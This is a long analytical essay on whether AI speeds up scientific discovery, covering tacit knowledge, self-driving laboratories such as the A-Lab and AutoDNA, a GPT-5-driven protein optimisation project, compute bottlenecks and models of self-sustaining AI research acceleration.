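### Does discovery depend on tacit knowledge?

The physicist Iulia Georgescu and the Harvard technology scholar Venkatesh Narayanamurti think these limits affect discovery as well as routine laboratory work. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, they argue that AI will struggle to make truly novel discoveries in many fields because it learns mainly from the published record.

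They compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. Publications are the tip, and they estimate that AI companies have legitimate access to less than half of them. Laboratory notebooks and technical reports, which are hard to find, are below the tip. The bottom is what scientists and technicians know from experience, much of it about failures and dead ends. Scientists and technicians pass this on in conversation, and some of it is lost when they leave. A model trained on papers will therefore learn much more about what worked than about how and why it worked.

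Georgescu and Narayanamurti concede that people could record some of this. AI could help collect failures from notebooks and turn them into guides, and scientists can film their procedures, though "seeing it done is not the same as doing it yourself". They think robots will eventually have to practise in the laboratory, as doctoral students do.

The novice trial is weak evidence for their argument. Its participants were trying to repeat established methods rather than discover anything, and some of their failures came from wrong advice on a step that required no manual skill.

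Google DeepMind's examples are more relevant and suggest that AI can produce good hypotheses from the written record. A team at Imperial College London led by the microbiologist José Penadés had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads antibiotic resistance. Before the team published its answer, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, one of the company's AI agents. Within two days it proposed five explanations and ranked the team's own first. In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's did.

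The company chose these examples, so they do not show how often the agent is wrong. Penadés also knew which problem was worth asking about and how to describe it. Georgescu and Narayanamurti mention users' prompts as one of the few ways tacit knowledge already reaches AI. In both cases, people had to run experiments to find out whether the idea was right.

OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a common laboratory method over several rounds of experiments, and report that the method became 79 times more efficient. This is a company's account of a deliberately simple test. The result supports the view that progress requires trial and error, but it also suggests that an AI system can learn this way if someone runs the experiments, records what happened and gives it the results.

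Georgescu and Narayanamurti accept that mathematics is an apparent exception, and attribute AI's success there to how thoroughly mathematicians document their work. But mathematics also differs from laboratory science because a computer can check many proofs quickly, without an experiment. Either difference, or both, may explain AI's success.

If missing tacit knowledge is the main problem in other fields, most of AI's ideas there should prove poor when tested. If slow testing is the main problem, many should be good but take a long time to confirm. The Co-Scientist examples favour the second explanation, but two selected successes are too few to decide between them.

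Georgescu and Narayanamurti suggest a more systematic test, in which researchers would train one model only on a field's successes and another on both its successes and failures, then compare them on the same benchmark. This would show how much recorded failures help an AI system, but it would not measure the skills that nobody has managed to record.

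## Laboratories run by AI and the backlog of untested ideas

Many scientists who use AI say they are collecting ideas faster than they can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years, such as physical experiments or data collection. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

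The scientists reported that AI saved them almost seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time into more research. Of those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share on checks, which for them often means running experiments.

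Hall also notes that the researchers recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The scientists judged their own bottlenecks, and nobody counted their hypotheses. The backlog is also only partly a laboratory problem. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that only about a quarter of the scientists said physical experiments or data collection held them up, or closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering. Google sells AI, so its figure for hours saved deserves more caution than its figure for the backlog, which does little to promote its products.

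A longer backlog does not have to mean slower progress. If a laboratory thinks of a ideas a month and can test m of them, the backlog grows by a − m a month, but the expected number of discoveries is

m · q

where q is the share of tested ideas that turn out to be right. A laboratory that runs eight tests a month and is right 10 percent of the time makes 0.8 discoveries a month, whether it has ten ideas to choose from or a hundred. More ideas help only if the laboratory can pick better ones, which raises q, or run more tests. The survey gives no information about q. Codreanu told Gamble that his team did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth considering.

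### Fast ideas beside slow tests

Google DeepMind expects the gap between proposing and testing hypotheses to widen in most fields. It argues that AI agents make hypotheses abundant at low cost, while testing them remains physical and therefore slow and expensive. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) points out that the main exceptions are mathematics and parts of theoretical computer science, where ideas can be both proposed and checked entirely on a computer.

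Google DeepMind's two examples from Co-Scientist show the difference in speed between proposing an idea and testing it. In one, the agent took two days to suggest to José Penadés that some bacteria acquire tails from viruses and use them to enter new host species. Google DeepMind says that having this idea at the start would have saved his team years. That is plausible, but the team would still have needed experiments to confirm it. Penadés could recognise the correct answer immediately only because his laboratory had already done those experiments.

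Gary Peltz did not know in advance which drugs would work against liver scarring, so he had to test them on live human liver cells. The two that worked also helped the cells to regenerate. Some of the drug combinations that Co-Scientist suggested for leukaemia also suppressed the growth of leukaemia cells in culture, according to the Russian news agency ТАСС's *Разработанная в Google система научного ИИ создала новую терапию острого лейкоза*. Cells in a dish are a proxy for patients, and any of these drugs would still need clinical trials.

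Google DeepMind wants governments to pay for more testing capacity. Scientists could, for example, rent bench space in public laboratories or book time in shared automated ones. The company has an interest in this proposal, since more testing would make its agents more useful and it is investing in automated laboratories. But many scientists already struggle to get time in experimental facilities, so the proposal would make sense even without AI.

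### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory combines automated equipment with software that chooses the next experiment from the results of earlier ones. Such laboratories predate language models. Adam, a "robot scientist" whose design was first described in 2004, generated hypotheses about yeast genes and tested them with its own equipment. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* reports that people later confirmed its conclusions by hand. Its successor, Eve, picked out promising drug compounds instead of screening every one. Genesis, a later yeast system, grows its cultures in tiny automated vessels. *Genesis-DB* describes a database that lets the system's software use past results to plan further experiments.

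The details differ, but the loop usually goes like this:

1. People set a goal that an instrument can measure, such as the cost of a gram of protein, and decide which materials and machines the software may use.
2. The software proposes a batch of experiments.
3. A program checks that the equipment can carry them out, and turns them into commands for each machine.
4. Robots mix the ingredients and move the samples between instruments.
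5. The samples react, bake or grow.
6. Instruments measure the results, and software converts the readings into a score.
7. The software uses the scores to choose the next batch, and the loop repeats until it reaches the goal or somebody stops it.

The first step rules out a lot of research, because scientists often do not know in advance what to measure. The sixth step can also go wrong without anyone noticing, as happened at Berkeley.

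### Berkeley's A-Lab

The University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run the A-Lab, which makes new solid materials. Its robots mix powders, bake them and scan the product with X-rays. In 2023 its researchers reported in Nature that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days without human help.

*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and that the journal later published a correction. X-rays scatter off a crystal in a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Similar crystals can give similar patterns, so a match between the measured and expected patterns may not prove that the robots have made the intended material. The experiments took days, but the correction came about two years after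 the paper. Interpreting the results was the slow step in this case, and more robots would only have produced more samples to interpret.

Sisson reports that the A-Lab now runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It operates all night, but a jammed rack or spilled sample can still stop it. The system then alerts a graduate student, who looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed. People also maintain the machines and decide what to investigate. Early on, they had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could press its start button.

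### GPT-5 and 36,000 recipes for making protein

The largest of these projects used GPT-5 to improve cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins with the contents of broken-open cells instead of living cells. OpenAI supplied the model, and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks ran the experiments in its automated laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues report in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* that the system tested 36,000 recipes in six months to find the cheapest way to make a fluorescent protein. The more protein a recipe produces, the more brightly the sample glows, so a machine can score each recipe in moments.

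The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with the previous record of $698 from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. The new recipe also produced 27 percent more protein per litre. Jewett, who had no obvious reason to flatter a project that had just beaten his own, called the work "a pretty big deal" in Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*.

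It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because people did more than load the machines:

- Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions for the robots and bought new ingredients that the model had asked for.
- When repeated tests of the same recipe gave very different results, the staff changed several ingredient solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately. This cut the typical variation from over 40 percent to 17 percent.
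- Halfway through, the staff improved the cell extract and the DNA. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the Stanford group's paper.

Results improved sharply after the last set of changes, but nobody tested those changes separately. The project also had no comparison group in which people or a simpler algorithm chose the recipes.

Multiplying each cost per gram by the grams of protein per litre shows that a litre of the reaction mixture became about $390 cheaper. Roughly five-sixths of that saving came from using less cell extract and less DNA. The standard procedure fixed the amounts of both for every reaction, so GPT-5 apparently was not responsible for this part of the saving. It did choose the other ingredients, which had to give a high yield with less extract.

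GPT-5 contributed useful ideas. Before it received the Stanford paper, it had suggested several ingredients that the paper found important. Only two of the 480 plates of experiments in the main series had serious design errors. In one of them, a unit conversion error left every sample containing only sugar.

The reactions normally took 20 hours, even with automation. At that rate, six months would allow more than 200 consecutive rounds. The project had only six main rounds, each with thousands of recipes, so reaction time did not limit the number of rounds. People needed time to improve the materials, buy ingredients and change the information given to the model. The project ran half of its 480 plates in the last two months, after more of this work was done.

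The tests were also proxies. The system screened recipes in tiny wells, where less oxygen reaches the mixture, and the record cost came from larger tubes that people filled by hand. Of the six best recipes, the cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the wells:

| Recipe | Grams per litre in small wells | Grams per litre in tubes | Cost per gram in tubes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 3.04 | $422 |
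| 2 | 0.33 | 3.01 | $425 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 3.04 | $430 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 2.92 | $446 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 2.77 | $466 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 2.75 | $470 |

The table suggests that tests in the wells were poor at ranking the best recipes, and that the staff were wise to retest a varied selection. It does not show that the wells were useless, because these six recipes had already done well enough in them to get a second test, and some of the measurements vary a lot.

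When the team used the fifth recipe to make twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test clearly showed only six of them. A recipe that works well for one protein may therefore need more work for another.

### AutoDNA

AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates more of the planning. Its developers published a preliminary account in 2025 and a paper in Nature on 4 November 2026. A user describes an experiment in ordinary language. One AI agent then plans the procedure, others search the literature and check which chemicals are in stock, and another writes the code for the machines. If the result is disappointing, another agent suggests why.

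In *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) first tried AutoDNA on a test for particular DNA sequences. It gave the same positive and negative results as people did for eight samples. The agent that wrote the code added an unrequested command to close the tubes during heating. An experienced technician would do this without thinking, so the agent had apparently picked up at least some unstated laboratory practice from its training. But it could write usable code only after the system had described what each machine could do.

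The second task was to build DNA strands one base at a time. AutoDNA began with a yield of 93 percent per step. It changed the washing liquid, added a detergent and raised the concentrations of several ingredients. By the fourth round, the yield was 98 percent. In the fifth round, AutoDNA tried a shorter reaction and stopped after the yield fell slightly.

Small gains per step are valuable here, as in a chip factory, because they compound over the steps. For the eight-base strand in the experiment, the share of strands with no failed step rises from 56 to 85 percent. For a strand of 100 bases, it would rise from less than 0.1 percent to about 13 percent. AutoDNA's final result was about as good as the best that people had published. Reaching it in five rounds is impressive, but the system could read the literature, so it may have had a good idea of where to look.

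The developers also found that running similar procedures side by side instead of one after another cut the total time from 23.9 hours to 6.6. This raised throughput but did not speed up the chemistry itself.

The hardest task was to store digital data in DNA and read it back. According to 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, AutoDNA did this without errors in 11,382 machine operations in the published version; the 2025 account gave over 9,300. If any fault would ruin the run, a failure rate of only 1 in 16,000 per operation would give it no better than an even chance of finishing. One success does not show how often the system would succeed again. People also still have to restock and maintain the machines.

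### What automation shortens

Automation can shorten the handling of samples, the choice of the next test and the hours when nobody is at work. It cannot shorten the time a reaction takes under given conditions, so Amdahl's law limits how much faster each round can become. Suppose everything except the reaction takes 28 hours by hand, including a night and an evening when nobody is there, and 3.5 hours with robots. These figures are made up, but they show how much depends on the reaction time:

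| Reaction or growth time | One round by hand | One round with robots | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 29 hours | 4.5 hours | 6.4 times |
| 20 hours | 48 hours | 23.5 hours | 2.0 times |
| 6 weeks | 1,036 hours | 1,011.5 hours | 1.02 times |

The A-Lab's hundredfold figure therefore probably reflects many samples in progress at once rather than a single round. Even if a person needed a full week of other work and waiting for each sample, a single round could be a hundred times faster only if the baking took no more than about 1.7 hours, and powders often need longer.

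Choosing experiments better can reduce the number needed, which saves time however long each one takes. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a system from 2021 that optimised an enzyme test by trying only 7 percent of the possible combinations of settings. The saving depends on the results following a pattern that the software can learn, and on measurements being reliable enough to show that pattern.

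Living cells are harder to work with. The same review describes a laboratory that worked out how to grow retinal cells and kept them free of contamination for long periods. It tested 143 sets of conditions, compared with the 36,000 protein recipes. The tasks are too different for a fair comparison, but a mixture that glows after 20 hours is easier to test in bulk than a culture that robots must feed and keep clean.

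The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. By contrast, Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, expects humanoid robots with dexterous hands to handle mice and slice tissue within a few years, so that laboratories can do trial and error on an industrial scale. If he is right, many more animal experiments could run in parallel. But a 12-week treatment would still take 12 weeks, and using more animals would cost more and raise ethical objections.

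One-off experiments are a poor fit for robots too, because somebody has to set up the equipment and write the instructions. If this takes F hours and automation then saves s hours per run, it pays off only after

F / s

runs. With 200 hours of preparation and two hours saved each time, that is 100 runs. An AI agent that writes the code, as in AutoDNA, makes F smaller. That could be more important than faster robots, since many laboratories rarely repeat an experiment 100 times.

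Finally, tests in an automated laboratory still cost money. Smith and colleagues say that chemicals and disposable items, rather than staff, account for most of the cost. Running ten times as many tests would therefore cost several times as much, unless each test became smaller or cheaper. Zou also warns that the laboratories can be too expensive to build.

### Which ideas get tested

A laboratory with more ideas than it can test has to choose among them, and Codreanu expects AI to help by scoring hypotheses on feasibility, novelty and expected value. The protein project was a small test of this. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs. The best recipes came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs, and results improved in later rounds without any scoring. Smith and colleagues do not consider this conclusive, because the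 low-scoring designs that were never tested might have been worse still. But the scores did not obviously help, even for a simple goal with plenty of data.

AI may also influence which questions scientists ask. About half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said research in their field had become broader and more ambitious.

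Publication records also support the first of these answers. Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Persuasion's *The Real Reason Science Is Broken* reports their finding that scientists who used AI published three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics scientists studied shrank by almost 5 percent, and their engagement with one another's work fell by 22 percent. Hao and colleagues think AI draws research towards topics that already have plenty of data.

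The figures for individual scientists are weak evidence that AI made them more productive, because ambitious or well-funded scientists may have been quicker to adopt it. The 5 percent narrowing is modest but easier to believe, because AI tools need data to work on. Self-driving laboratories could narrow research further, because they favour questions whose answers a machine can score quickly and repeatedly.

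Direct evidence on whether AI leads to more discoveries is scarce, and in 2025 MIT disowned a widely cited paper that had seemed to provide some. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, had claimed in the 2024 paper that an AI tool greatly increased the number of new materials that scientists at a large company discovered. MIT said it had no confidence in the data, so the paper's figures are not a sound basis for estimating AI's effect on research.

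## AI research, where the experiments are computations

AI research avoids many of the delays in the earlier cases because most of its experiments are computations. To test a new way of training a language model, a researcher writes code, trains a model on computer chips and measures how well it performs. She doesn't have to grow cells or recruit patients, and with enough chips she can run many tests at once. A colleague can also copy her code and the trained model exactly, which nobody could do with the TEA laser.

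If AI systems did this research, they could help build better ones, which would then do the research faster. How far this could go depends partly on whether the experiments would slow it down.

### Chips and training runs

The experiments need compute, meaning time on chips and the electricity to run them. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Only 9.6 percent of this went on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models, among other things. OpenAI's projected spending for 2025 was about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

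Companies behind the leaders could in theory skip many experiments by copying what worked, so final runs would take up a larger share of their R&D compute spending. That share was 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax, which fits this idea, but only 12.3 percent at its competitor Z.ai. Three companies are too few to settle the question. Even a company that understood a competitor's method immediately would have to train a new model, which might take three months, according to Epoch AI.

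The largest training runs have been getting longer, by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, as Epoch AI estimates. But a company that starts a long run early misses later improvements in algorithms and chips. Suppose these improve together at a continuous rate g, and the company must finish by a fixed date. If it starts L years before that date, the useful training it gets is proportional to

L · e^(−gL)

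which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI's figures are a threefold improvement in algorithms and a 1.35-fold improvement in chips for the money each year. These give g = 1.4 and a longest worthwhile run of 8.6 months, which matches its central estimate. On current trends, the largest runs will reach this length around 2027, and developers will then have to use more chips if they want to keep scaling up training at the same rate.

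The same formula implies that faster progress would shorten the longest worthwhile run. If algorithms improved tenfold each year, the limit would fall to 4.6 months.

### Can researchers make up for a shortage of compute?

Researchers with little compute can think harder before each experiment, design more informative tests, and stop unpromising ones early. People disagree about how much this can make up for the lack of compute.

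Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out from how AI companies spend their money. Compute has become much cheaper relative to staff, so if the two are good substitutes, companies should have shifted heavily towards compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution, in

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If σ is above 1, adding researchers can keep speeding up progress even when compute is fixed. If it is below 1, a fixed amount of compute eventually sets a ceiling.

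The elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute, σ, was estimated at 2.58 from 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. At that value, researchers and compute are good substitutes.

However, as the leading models grow, the same amount of compute pays for fewer experiments of their size. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, in which they replaced total research compute with the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run:

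E = x · K / T

Here T is the compute used to train the company's models, and x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. If a run with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, x is 1,000. With this input, the estimate of σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing unless the company also ran more experiments.

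A self-sustaining speed-up in AI research is plausible if the estimate of 2.58 is right but not if the true figure is near zero, and the data are too poor to tell which. Whitfill and Wu did not have figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes K/T identical for every company and year, so the frontier-scale estimate concerns an input that never changes in the data. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

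Denain and Wu's later figures imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other R&D compute as on final training runs. A wrong ratio would not bias either estimate as long as it stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

### When small runs mislead

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that laboratories may not need frontier-scale experiments, because they can extrapolate from small ones. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer experiments near that size. If those experiments had been the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but apparently it didn't. More efficient algorithms also reduce the compute needed to run an experiment at a given level of capability.

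Forethought also doubts that estimates of σ from manufacturing apply to AI. Those estimates imply that unlimited brilliant researchers could speed up progress by at most 2 to 100 times, and Forethought finds a limit below 10 implausible. In the note, which it describes as rough, Forethought gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improvements alone could produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

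A small run is a proxy for a large one, and it misleads when a method's advantage depends on scale. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. Researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory was plentiful, so it seemed to offer little, but it became valuable when models grew. Layer normalisation, by contrast, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still common in large models.

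Suppose a new method is only 0.9 times as compute-efficient as the old one at a thousandth of frontier compute, but this ratio grows 1.5-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. At frontier scale, the new method would be about three times as efficient as the old one. A laboratory that tested it only at the smallest scale would reject it. With a second test at ten times the compute, the laboratory would see that the new method was 1.35 times as efficient and improving with scale. These numbers are made up, but they show why researchers compare several scales before extrapolating.

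Josephson and his colleagues trained a small version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with three improvements that work at any scale. Together these were equivalent to a 3.5-fold increase in compute. The team estimated from published work that the transformer, the design behind most language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain for large models but little or none at small scale. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gains to advances that depend on scale.

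That percentage deserves little weight, because gains of this kind multiply rather than add. On a logarithmic scale, a 50-fold gain is only about three times as large as a 3.5-fold one. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances the team found were the transformer and its derivatives, so the figure mostly reflects one invention. The team also ran its tests at only one size and relied on the literature for other sizes.

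Josephson's reply to Forethought is more persuasive. He suspects that progress continued because the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of powerful chips, enough to reveal many scale-dependent effects. If so, a laboratory still needs a lot of compute, but not constant frontier-scale runs. DeepSeek's V3 model shows how much a company can do with less compute. Its final training run used about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as Meta's Llama 3.1, on less powerful chips. Even so, Josephson says V3's most useful innovations work best at scale.

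Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at frontier scale. They suggest that researchers may have favoured methods for large models because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that need less of it, so progress may depend less on scale than the past figures imply.

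### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues also work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates if

a · u · c > 1

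where

- a is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort;
- u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI capability;
- c is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become e times (about 2.7 times) more efficient.

They set a at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and this gives c = 6.5. So u must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point.

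There is hardly any direct evidence on u. In a survey, engineers at Anthropic said that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies did not clearly show any benefit to engineers. Dividing ln(4) by 16 gives about 9 percent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough, though it seems to be getting stronger.

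The conclusion is sensitive to the inputs, as a few rough recalculations show:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Estimated gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| As Cunningham and colleagues have it | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, the highest estimate they cite | 7% | 9% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 15% | 17% |
| Staff time counts for only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |

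The last row probably makes the most important correction. A fourfold gain for engineers does not quadruple research if experiments also need compute, and a third is roughly the share of model development costs that goes to salaries in one estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain. Both points support the conclusion that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, though the second and third rows show that the margin could be small or soon disappear.

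An acceleration could also be temporary. AI may be best at improving parts of the work that are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster. If software already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency, and progress then depends on the parts AI cannot improve. A shortage of compute for experiments would have a similar effect, because each further gain in AI capability would add less to research.

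### Efficiency and capability

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single measure of AI progress hides the difference between capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. Standard models instead treat researchers as interchangeable units, which implies that enough first-year students could outperform a leading scientist.

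Self-sustaining acceleration needs fast progress in both efficiency and capability. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks that AI cannot do become the bottleneck. If only capability improves, the supply of AI labour does not grow, and the same stock of chips has to cover more tasks.

Tadepalli gives each kind of progress a return, which has to exceed 1:

efficiency return = g_E / g_R

capability return = g_C / [(1 − σ) · g_R]

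Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency, g_R is the growth rate of research staff, and g_C is the rate of decline in the share of work that only humans can do. This σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. When tasks are poor substitutes, σ is low and the remaining human work is a tighter constraint.

The efficiency return is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07, barely above the threshold. Tadepalli derived the capability return, 3.45, from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Using the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work that still needs people. The estimate assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, so it doesn't account for short decisions that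 require unusually good judgement.

He then varied the inputs within their plausible ranges 200,000 times:

| Result | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both returns above 1 | 49% |
| Only the capability return above 1 | 37% |
| Only the efficiency return above 1 | 7% |
| Neither above 1 | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 percent is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. His more reliable finding is that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, because it had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs combined.

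Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but leaves out the compute their experiments need. Adding experiments as a further constraint could only lower the share of simulations with self-sustaining acceleration. His results are compatible with the 9 percent estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, because he projects where current trends would eventually lead, while they estimate how strong the feedback has been recently.

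### What the companies report

Most figures on how much AI speeds up AI research come from the companies that sell it. Cunningham and colleagues collect several:

- Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- When Anthropic compared research decisions by people and by its Mythos Preview model, the model did better 64 percent of the time. Its 2025 models had done better about half the time.
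- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress because AI can write more code than a task needs. OpenAI's figure measures how much compute it uses rather than the results, and even a 100-fold increase could start from a tiny share.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its research AI has automated. It divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. But Tadepalli notes that the company has published only overall shares, not the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders cannot check the results.

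Even an accurate estimate of the share of work done by AI would not show how much faster research is going. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.33 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. Engineers who write code several times faster may still have to wait for experiments, or may spend longer deciding what to try.

Evidence from outside the companies is thinner and less impressive. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey put their productivity gain from AI at 1.4 to 2 times, well below the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported, though both figures are self-reported. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra, who studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses in the AI's judgement about what to try and in its execution. Four attempts are too few to show how common these weaknesses are.

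### Mathematics without experiments

A computer can check a mathematical proof without an experiment if somebody writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. The computer cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended, so a person still has to read the statement. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean can also take a lot of work, though AI can increasingly help.

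Cunningham and colleagues expect that if AI progress became self-sustaining, the fastest gains would be in tasks that are easy to check. AI might then solve long-standing puzzles in mathematics while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

About 25 percent of mathematics preprints on a major public server acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 percent in April, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Authors may have become more willing to disclose it, so actual use may have grown more slowly. Only 6 percent credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

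In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with Lean proofs, which a computer can check. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so mathematicians will have to read them or translate them into Lean before anyone can rely on them.

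## Economic models of research with slow experiments

Mathematicians can sometimes make progress with ideas alone, but researchers in most fields also need experiments. Economists can use a standard formula for combining two inputs to calculate how far extra ideas can speed up research when the number of experiments stays the same. The answer depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily ideas can replace experiments.

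### Ideas and experiments in one formula

Let A be the supply of ideas and E the supply of experiments, both relative to today, so that each starts at 1. If they carry equal weight, research output is

Y = [½ · A^((s − 1)/s) + ½ · E^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

where s is the elasticity of substitution (the σ in the estimates for AI research). Output here means progress per year, so at Y = 2 a laboratory learns in one year what now takes it two.

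Suppose E stays at 1 while A grows without limit. If s is below 1, the exponent (s − 1)/s is negative, so the term with A shrinks to zero. Only the term for experiments remains:

Y → (½)^(s/(s − 1)) = 2^(s/(1 − s))

| s | Output with 10 times the ideas | Output with 1,000 times the ideas | Output with unlimited ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
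| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

At s = 1 the formula becomes √(A · E). With E fixed, progress can still grow without limit, but ten times the progress takes a hundred times the ideas. When s is above 1, research could in principle continue without experiments.

Doubling the ideas achieves nearly the whole gain when s is 0.2, but when s is 0.8, a thousandfold increase raises output only about halfway to the limit. For any s below 1, the limit is proportional to E, so a laboratory with abundant ideas doubles its output by doubling its experiments.

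Equal weights mean that ideas account for half the cost of research at the start. If they account for a share p instead, the limit is

(1/(1 − p))^(s/(1 − s))

At s = 0.5 this is 1/(1 − p), which is Amdahl's law with shares of cost in place of shares of time.

Holding E at 1 also assumes that scientists who no longer need to think up ideas do not run more experiments instead. If thinking had taken half their time and experiments needed only people, E would double, and the limit at s = 0.5 would rise from 2 to 4. In practice, experiments also need chemicals and disposable items, which cost more than staff in the GPT-5 protein project, and bench skills, which take practice.

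### Why s varies

A field has a high s if better ideas reduce the number of trials it needs, and this usually requires good theory. Mittasch had no theory he could use to choose a catalyst.

There seem to be no good estimates of s for any laboratory science. The two estimates for AI research, 2.58 and roughly zero, are too far apart to be much help. Most others are for capital and labour across whole industries. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a review with an average of 0.3 and two other studies with values between 0.4 and 0.7. These values may be a poor guide to s for ideas and experiments in a laboratory.

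The time horizon also matters, because a laboratory has to work with its existing equipment and procedures over a few months, while over decades scientists can use ideas to build simulators and faster instruments, or turn to questions that need fewer trials. Similarly, in Jones and Tonetti's model, capital and labour are easier to substitute for each other when firms have time to switch tasks from people to machines.

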